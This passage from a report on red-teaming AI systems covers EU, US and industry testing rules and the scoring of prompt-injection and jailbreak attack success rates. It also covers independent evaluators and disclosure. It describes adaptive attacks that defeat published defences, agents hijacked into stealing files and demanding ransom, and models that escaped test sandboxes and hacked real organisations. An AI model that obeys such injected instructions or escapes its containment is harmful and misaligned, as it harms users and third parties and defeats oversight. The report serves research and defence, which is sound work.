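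Signatories must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip this for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company can't afford to lose that client, even if its contract promises complete freedom, while an evaluator with 20 clients can afford to lose one.

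The company sends the AI Office the results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five are enough to show what the test looked like, but they would probably miss rare failures. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the chance of a success appearing among the five would be about 0.5 per cent.

### The Code of Practice on theft and intruders

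The other kind of red-teaming is much closer to a traditional red team exercise. Signatories must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The aim is to prevent theft of the model, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

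The goal has to include two groups of attackers. Samwald and colleagues define the "non-state external threat" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. This definition is far more precise than anything in CA-8(2) because it specifies the attackers' skill, numbers, time, budget and starting position.

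It also allows a rough check on the size of a test. If "several months" means four, ten people would work about 170 person-weeks. Three testers working for 12 weeks, the minimum for a bank's TLPT, would work 36 person-weeks. If they failed to break in, that would not show that the company could withstand the ten-person group. The company could hire a larger team or give the testers a leg-up.

The other group is insiders, including disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have taken a job at the company, and AI models themselves. A model might try to copy its own files to a computer outside the company, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. The company must also consider "other expected threat actors", so it should name a foreign intelligence service if it expects one to attack, but the company itself decides which attackers to expect.

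To show that its defences meet the goal, the company carries out "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" to test its network and physical access controls. The Code doesn't specify whether the exercises should be secret, how long they should last or who should run them. The company needs outside security reviews only if it lacks the expertise itself. Even so, the named attackers set a useful minimum for the exercises. A company could hardly show that it can stop ten professionals with €1 million by having two employees send colleagues a single fake email, as in the weak exercise under CA-8(2).

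Under the Code, companies should test their defences against insiders through "periodic personnel integrity testing", which works only on people. The Code also recommends isolating models in sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, but it lists no specific exercise for testing whether a model can get out. The Security Goal covers such an escape, so a careful company would add the test anyway.

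### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission is meant to start by requesting documents and escalate from there, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also impose fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

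The AI Office began with those requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the first ones on 29 August, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations.

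*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

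Any such case will have to deal with Article 2(8). Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes it as stating that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests. The Huxiu article adds, in support of this view, that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market. A company that never intends to sell a model might therefore have no duty to test it.

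Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, warns against confusing the question of whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses with the question of what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. On the second question, Pistillo cites Article 55 and the Code, under which companies manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission likewise considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, according to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

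Pistillo argues that the Act applies to models that stay inside the company once staff start using them, unless their sole purpose is scientific research and development. Experiments before that point would arguably remain exempt. This reading is stronger for complete AI systems than for models, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that a research model available only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and argues that the Act may cover such models even if nobody outside the company ever uses them.

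The exemption is a weak excuse for skipping adversarial tests on a model that a company plans to sell, because the company needs documented test results when it releases the model. It is a better defence against complaints about how the company ran the test. On the lawyers' reading, the EU could require a company to find out whether its model can hack other computers but could not use the Act to punish it for letting the model do so during the test. The Commission might still argue, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, that the incidents revealed a failure of risk assessment.

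The same uncertainty affects accident reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

### American law and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and how it uses outside assessors. Pistillo points out that it must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, which the AI Act does not explicitly mention. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments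 and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The law does not prescribe red teaming or any other method of testing. The developer chooses which adversary to simulate, how much effort to make and who does the testing, and is liable if it breaks its own promises. This gives developers a reason to promise little, as does the blank in CA-8(2), where an organization fills in its own exercises. But the developer's framework is public, so customers and journalists can see a weak promise, whereas an agency's security plan usually stays private.

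Other states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers publish. According to the Huxiu article, Illinois's AI safety law lists development as well as release among the activities it regulates. The article adds that the main disclosure duties in state law still begin at deployment, and that the laws reach training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. Auditors can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, but this is different from attacking the model themselves.

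At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to check against. Neither deadline is for a red team exercise, although the standards could require one.

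### ETSI, ISO and Japan's AI Safety Institute

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned a British government code on AI security into a technical specification in 2025, and later into the European standard EN 304 223. The standard covers the whole life of an AI system and divides the work between the developer and the operator. It requires ("shall") developers to test whatever they release as part of a security assessment, and operators to test the system before they put it into use. It recommends ("should") that both hire independent security testers with relevant skills, so an organisation can comply without outside testers.

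Both parties must also analyse threats to their system, including AI-specific attacks such as poisoning the training data or working out what was in it. The standard therefore bases the test on known kinds of attack but does not specify the attacker's skill or patience. If the payroll agency bought its chatbot from a developer that followed the standard, it would still have to do its own testing. This makes sense because only the agency knows which databases it has connected to the chatbot.

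ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is less specific. An organisation seeking a certificate can adopt a control that requires it to define and document how it will check that its AI system works as intended. The organisation chooses the methods, and the standard does not require adversarial testing. The ISO and IEC committee on AI took up a separate document on red teaming, part 7 of its 42119 series on testing AI, but an organisation can obtain a 42001 certificate without using it.

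Japan's AI Safety Institute published its guide to red teaming in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The guide advises companies that develop or provide AI systems, mainly systems built on language models. It defines red teaming as checking a system's safety measures from an attacker's point of view. Its 15 steps run from setting up the team to following up on repairs, so they include the planning that was missing from the AI papers in the Software Engineering Institute's review.

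The Japanese guide also has the team decide how much the testers will know about the system and whether they will attack the live version or a copy, but it doesn't recommend a single answer. If a company includes these decisions in its report, readers can use them to judge the result, even if the company chose an easy test.

### Catalogues from private organisations

Customers often want evidence about an AI product before any law requires it, and private organisations have written catalogues of controls for auditors to use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 controls in 18 areas. The matrix builds on the association's older catalogue for cloud services and adds controls on attacks against models. The older catalogue calls for periodic penetration tests by independent third parties. As in SP 800-53, the organisation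 being tested decides how often to run them.

Companies seeking certification under AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, must have a third party test their agent's resistance to hostile inputs at least every three months. Other third-party tests cover harmful outputs, invented facts and misuse of the tools connected to the agent. Quarterly tests suit products whose underlying model may change several times a year. The company also arranges insurance against AI failures, so it has a financial reason to want tests that find real problems. But the standard doesn't set how much effort goes into each test, and four shallow tests a year may find fewer problems than one thorough test.

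OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published a guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. The guide is free advice and does not lead to a certificate. It divides the work into four phases, which cover the model, the safeguards and other software around it, the infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. A team that followed all four would test the payroll chatbot's access to the salary database as well as its replies, and would also have a good chance of finding the portal's payslip flaw.

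### How the instruments compare

The table compares these texts on the six components of a realistic attack. A dash means the text leaves the matter to the organisation or doesn't address it. The White House Accord is absent because its standards are not yet due.

The EU requires tests of banks to be kept secret from the defenders, but none of the AI texts does. Leaving this out is reasonable when testing whether a model gives dangerous advice, since there may be no defenders to surprise. It is harder to justify when testing whether a model can be stolen, because that is an ordinary break-in at a company with networks, guards and a security team. The EU could apply most of its TLPT rules to that case with few changes.

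| Instrument | Adversary | Goals | Means | Knowledge and access | State of the defences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | – | Systemic risks | State-of-the-art tools | – | – | – |
| AI Act, Article 15 (no adversarial test required) | Unauthorised third parties | Change the system's use, outputs or performance | Poisoning, deceptive inputs and other listed attacks | – | – | – |
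| Code of Practice, model behaviour | People who might misuse the model, from the company's scenarios | Four listed risks, plus any others the company identifies | At least equal to those people's ability to draw out the model's capabilities | Includes versions with few safeguards, as appropriate | Safeguards tested under attack | Usually at least 20 business days, including preparation |
| Code of Practice, company security | Ten professionals; insiders, including AI models | Steal, release or gain access to the model | Up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for the outsiders | No prior access for outsiders; insiders have it | – | Several months for the outside attackers; no length set for the exercise |
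| California SB 53 | – | Catastrophic harm | – | – | – | – |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | – | – | Attacks identified in the threat analysis | – | – | Before release and before use; no length set |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Japan's red teaming guide | An attacker chosen by the team | Chosen by the team | Chosen by the team | The team decides and records it | Live system or a copy | – |
| AI Controls Matrix | – | – | – | – | – | "Periodic" |
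| AIUC-1 | – | Several listed kinds of failure | Hostile inputs, among others | – | – | At least every three months; no length set |
| OWASP guide | Chosen by the team | Chosen by the team | Attacks on the model and the software around it | – | Includes the system in use | – |

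## How is an attack on an AI system scored?

A network exercise has a simple score. The red team either reached its goal or fell short, and the defenders either noticed or didn't.

An AI model can respond differently to the same attack each time, so testers repeat their attacks and report an attack success rate. This is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reached their goal.

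An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether testers count attempts or tasks. Suppose they attack the payroll agency's email assistant 50 times in each of its 20 mailboxes, and obtain a salary file once from each of ten mailboxes. They have succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts and 50 per cent of mailboxes, and the assistant's supplier would probably prefer to publish the lower figure.

### The US government's hijacking tests

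NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, gave an early demonstration of how much an attack success rate depends on the attacks used. Its January 2025 *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of "agent hijacking", or indirect prompt injection against an AI agent.

The tests used AgentDojo, a free test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, with imitation tools for the agent to use. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across planted text instructing it to do a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

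CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of workspace tasks and scored them on other workspace tasks, so an attack couldn't do well merely by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new attack 81 per cent. Both figures are for the same model, so the whole increase came from better attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

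CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, where attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. The mildest task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal and delete the user's files and then demand a ransom. The average doesn't show these differences in severity, or that success rates varied widely between tasks. The agent often agreed to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent.

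### How repeated attempts change the rate

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 92 per cent chance in 50. A gang can send 50 emails for almost nothing, so a system may be poorly protected even if the success rate for one attempt looks low.

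Measured rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares measured and predicted rates for CAISI's tests and for two later Anthropic models. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from the technology news site VentureBeat and are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards.

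| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

One reason for the gap is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed on one of ten tasks and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate for one attempt is 5 per cent. After ten attempts at each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the first task and has failed on the other nine, so the average is about 10 per cent, while the formula gives 40 per cent. Whenever tasks differ like this, putting their average into the formula gives too high an answer.

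The formula can also give too low an answer because it treats the tenth attempt as no better than the first. An attacker who studies nine failures may write a much better tenth email. To find out what 100 attempts would achieve, testers have to make all 100 and decide whether the attacker is allowed to learn from earlier ones.

### What zero successes can rule out

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, describes the company's tests of the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the card gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser.

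Even if no attack succeeds in testing, there may still be a small risk. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so testers who see no successes can rule out higher rates with about 95 per cent confidence. For 129 scenarios, 3/n is 2.3 per cent. Ruling out a success rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

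This calculation assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter, and it covers only the attacks that the testers used. If a team had tried only weak attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it might have recorded a long run of failed attacks. The 3/n rule would then have given a low upper limit on the success rate of those attacks, but it would not have predicted the 81 per cent.

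### Attackers who adapt to the defence

CAISI's new attacks worked better because they were designed for one model. An adaptive attacker also keeps changing the attack in response to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) automates this with a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. This attacker needs no access to the target's internals.

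The broadest evidence on such attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

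Two of the defences try to keep the model on the user's real request, for example by repeating it after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search for better wordings succeeded against both more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the search. The team also tested four filters that inspect text for attacks. Three let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

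An attack's success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. One defence, MELON, secretly runs the model a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know the details of the defence, because designers can't count on keeping them secret.

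The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selection of scenarios, while the more than 500 participants in a human red teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them. This doesn't show that a typical person would outperform the search.

The study also does not show how much effort a criminal would need to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail at all. The Common Criteria's attack potential score would also count the time, skill and equipment behind each success. A defence that experts can break in a day with a cluster of processors may still stop an opportunist who copies last year's jailbreak from a website.

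More recent work limits what the attacker can do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an attacker who uses the same fixed web page against every defence with an attacker who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. A third attacker reuses pages that worked on a different agent, without practising on the target. Readers can then tell which results apply to an attacker who owns a copy of the product and which to one who doesn't.

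### Public competitions

Competitions let many inventive people attack the same models. Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

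Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4 per cent, but the published average is 12.7 per cent. The gap is probably because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. Attacks planted in outside data succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every attack had to go through outside data. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

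The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or 35 per cent, and they beat Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so the attackers showed little sign of running out of ideas.

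Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Gemini's rate rose to 45 per cent and Opus 4.5's to 2.5 per cent, because the set contained only attacks that had worked on some model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a strong model and use it against weaker ones.

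Attacks often failed the second time, even on the model where they had originally worked. Most competition results come from a single try of each attack, so rerunning the whole contest would produce a somewhat different list of successes.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests partly because they help users compare models. The results support broad comparisons, because the organisers hid the models' names from participants, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and the ranking stayed largely the same in the reruns. But the companies being compared were closely involved. Anthropic proposed the 2026 study's competition and commented on its design, and its models did best.

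### Rates that developers reported in 2026

Developers now publish some of these rates when they release a model. The table gives results for prompt injection. The Opus 4.6 and 4.8 results are from VentureBeat, except for the 15-attempt result, which is from The Decoder. The Opus 5 results are also from The Decoder. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures as "robustness". The success rates in the table are 100 minus those figures.

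| Model | Test | Basis | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer through its screen | By the 200th attempt | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding, with an adaptive attacker | One attempt | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | After 15 attempts | 5.5% |
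| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test | After 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Direct attacks | OpenAI's robustness score | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Attacks through outside content | OpenAI's robustness score | 2.87% |

The fall from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent on the same test is good evidence of progress against those attacks. Most other rows can't be compared this way. On coding, for instance, the success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.8 is higher than for 200 attempts against Opus 4.6. The newer model may have become easier to hijack, or it may have faced a better attacker in a less restricted environment.

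OpenAI's models still have more trouble with attacks through outside content than with direct attacks. GPT-6 Sol's rate for attacks through outside content is 287 times its rate for direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. An email assistant is exposed mainly to attacks through outside content, so its buyer should give little weight to the 0.01 per cent rate for direct attacks.

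Jailbreak rates instead measure how often a user can get forbidden help from the model. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt would get past the safeguards on chemical weapons at 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

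### From a success rate to a risk

The chance that something bad will happen depends not only on the attack success rate but also on who attacks, how often, what they gain and whether anybody stops them. People can easily mistake the success rate alone for that chance.

AI red teams often describe the attacker vaguely, which makes it unclear what kind of attacker their success rates apply to. In the 2026 study, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal writing to the payroll agency would have to guess most of this. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. A real attacker might exchange several messages with the agent and adjust to each reply,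 which the contest didn't allow.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If 10,000 hostile emails a year reach the agency's assistant, a rate of 0.5 per cent means about 50 successes. If only five a year reach it, the assistant might go a decade without an incident. Testers can measure the rate in a laboratory, but they need threat intelligence to estimate the number of attempts.

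Many tests also rely on an automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and even a small error rate in the judge can greatly distort a low success rate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge recognises all 50 but also counts 1 per cent of the failures as successes. This adds about 100 false successes, so the reported rate is 1.5 per cent, three times the true rate of 0.5 per cent. A judge that misses real successes makes the reported rate too low.

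Scoring is simplest when a program can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending a file, and harder when another language model has to assess the reply. In the 2026 study, a model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and an attack counted as successful only if it scored above 7 on each. The organisers chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. Nasr and colleagues found automated judges unreliable and checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the 2025 competition, participants could appeal to human experts. This helps when a judge wrongly rejects an attack, but participants have little reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepts an attack that earns them a prize.

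The definition of success can affect the score more than the judge's accuracy does. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5 per cent because only about half of those attempts also met the other criteria, mainly concealment. For the agency, a stolen salary file is a loss even if the assistant admits to sending it. The lower figure is still useful, because a clerk who sees that admission can raise the alarm.

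This concealment test is the closest these studies come to measuring detection, and it covers only what the user could see in the final reply. The contest had no analysts on duty and no mail logs to examine. A red team exercise would also record how long the attack went unnoticed and whether the defenders' response worked.

The agency's response can greatly change the risk even when the model's hijack rate stays the same. Suppose each email has an independent 5 per cent chance of hijacking the assistant, and a gang keeps sending them until it succeeds or the agency blocks it. If each failed email gives the agency a 20 per cent chance of noticing and blocking the gang for good, the gang succeeds about 21 per cent of the time. If that chance is only 2 per cent, because nobody reads the alerts, the gang succeeds about 72 per cent of the time. The supplier can measure the hijack rate before it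 sells the assistant, but the agency has to test its own staff to measure how often they notice and block an attacker.

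## Who may attack an AI system, with whose permission and within what limits?

The company that measures an assistant's hijack rate usually also sells the assistant, so customers have good reason to ask who carried out the attacks. CA-8(1) requires penetration testers to be impartial but allows them to be the organisation's own staff. The EU requires banks that the ECB supervises directly to hire outside testers for every threat-led penetration test (TLPT).

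No AI rule described so far is as strict as that. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators but allows exceptions, and California only requires developers to disclose how much they used them. AI companies mostly rely on their own teams, hired experts and government institutes. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced another arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

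### Who employs the testers?

An in-house team can see almost everything and can start while a product is still being planned. If its members don't build or run the product, they could meet the independence requirement in CA-8(1). But the company pays them and decides what the public learns. Hired experts, like those who tested DALL·E 2 for OpenAI in 2022, can bring knowledge the company lacks, but they see only what their contract allows and may hope to be hired again.

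Government institutes depend on AI companies for access to models, though not for money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Testing is also voluntary under a framework the White House completed in August to assess how well advanced US models can hack, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. An institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to be tactful, although UK AISI's October report on Anthropic's Mythos 5 was blunt.

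The new arrangement began on 15 October, when Anthropic said it had given staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

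| Testers | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Whatever the company gives its staff | The company decides |
| Hired experts | Set by contract | Set by contract |
| UK AISI | Voluntary; can include models with their safeguards off | Publishes its own reports; agrees with the company who may see sensitive records |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Publishes its own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
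| Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish than METR |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the French technology site Clubic stressed the missing veto (Boero, 2026). The power to redact also proved important. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study wasn't a red team exercise, but it was an early trial of the publication terms. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help rival developers.

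METR was still allowed to share its broadest conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows. Banks also keep their TLPT results secret, but they have to show a summary to their supervisor. Unlike a supervisor, METR can't order Anthropic to repair anything.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

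The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The social ties are harder to judge. CA-8(1) rules out perceived as well as actual conflicts of interest, but only those over the system's development, operation or management. A friendship with one of the system's developers is a borderline case.

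Staffing is also a problem for the field as a whole. METR has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it is investigating the Anthropic test incidents described below. UK AISI has asked it to review another incident. A mistake or bias at METR could therefore affect most of the outside checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

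### Permission to attack somebody else's model

Many researchers test AI models without an invitation. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but this may breach the terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A company can't easily tell from a prompt whether the user is a researcher or a criminal, because both may ask the same question about nerve gas. It may close the account, which ends the research, or threaten to sue.

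The same terms can also restrict an organisation testing its own systems. The payroll agency can authorise an attack on its own mailboxes, but it rents the model behind its email assistant from a supplier. If the supplier's software detects a stream of hostile instructions, it might suspend the agency's account in the second week of the exercise, and 20 clerks would lose the assistant. The agency therefore needs the supplier's written consent as well as its own managers' signatures.

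In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two safe harbours, or promises not to punish people who test in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities vouch for researchers in advance. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its existing legal protection to cover some research on models.

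In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith research on their AI systems as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. This helps a researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks salaries, but it may not help one who shows that the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write imperfect English, because that isn't obviously a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher or closing their account.

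Researchers who find a flaw have to decide whom to tell. With ordinary software, they usually tell the maker in private, wait for a repair and then publish. But an attack on one AI model may also work on competing models. Many of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition did. A researcher who tells only Anthropic about such an attack leaves other developers' customers exposed, but telling more developers makes a leak more likely.

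*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system that passes each report to every developer affected. The reporting website FLARE-AI already does part of this. UK AISI also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards, and *Updates on AISI's work* dates the result to September 2025. The waiting period before a flaw is made public will be the hardest part to adapt, because it is meant to give the developer time to write a patch, and many jailbreaks have no patch.

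### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that AI agents in their tests had attacked organisations that had never agreed to take part. The tests were meant to measure how well the agents could hack, so the agents were both the attackers and the systems being tested.

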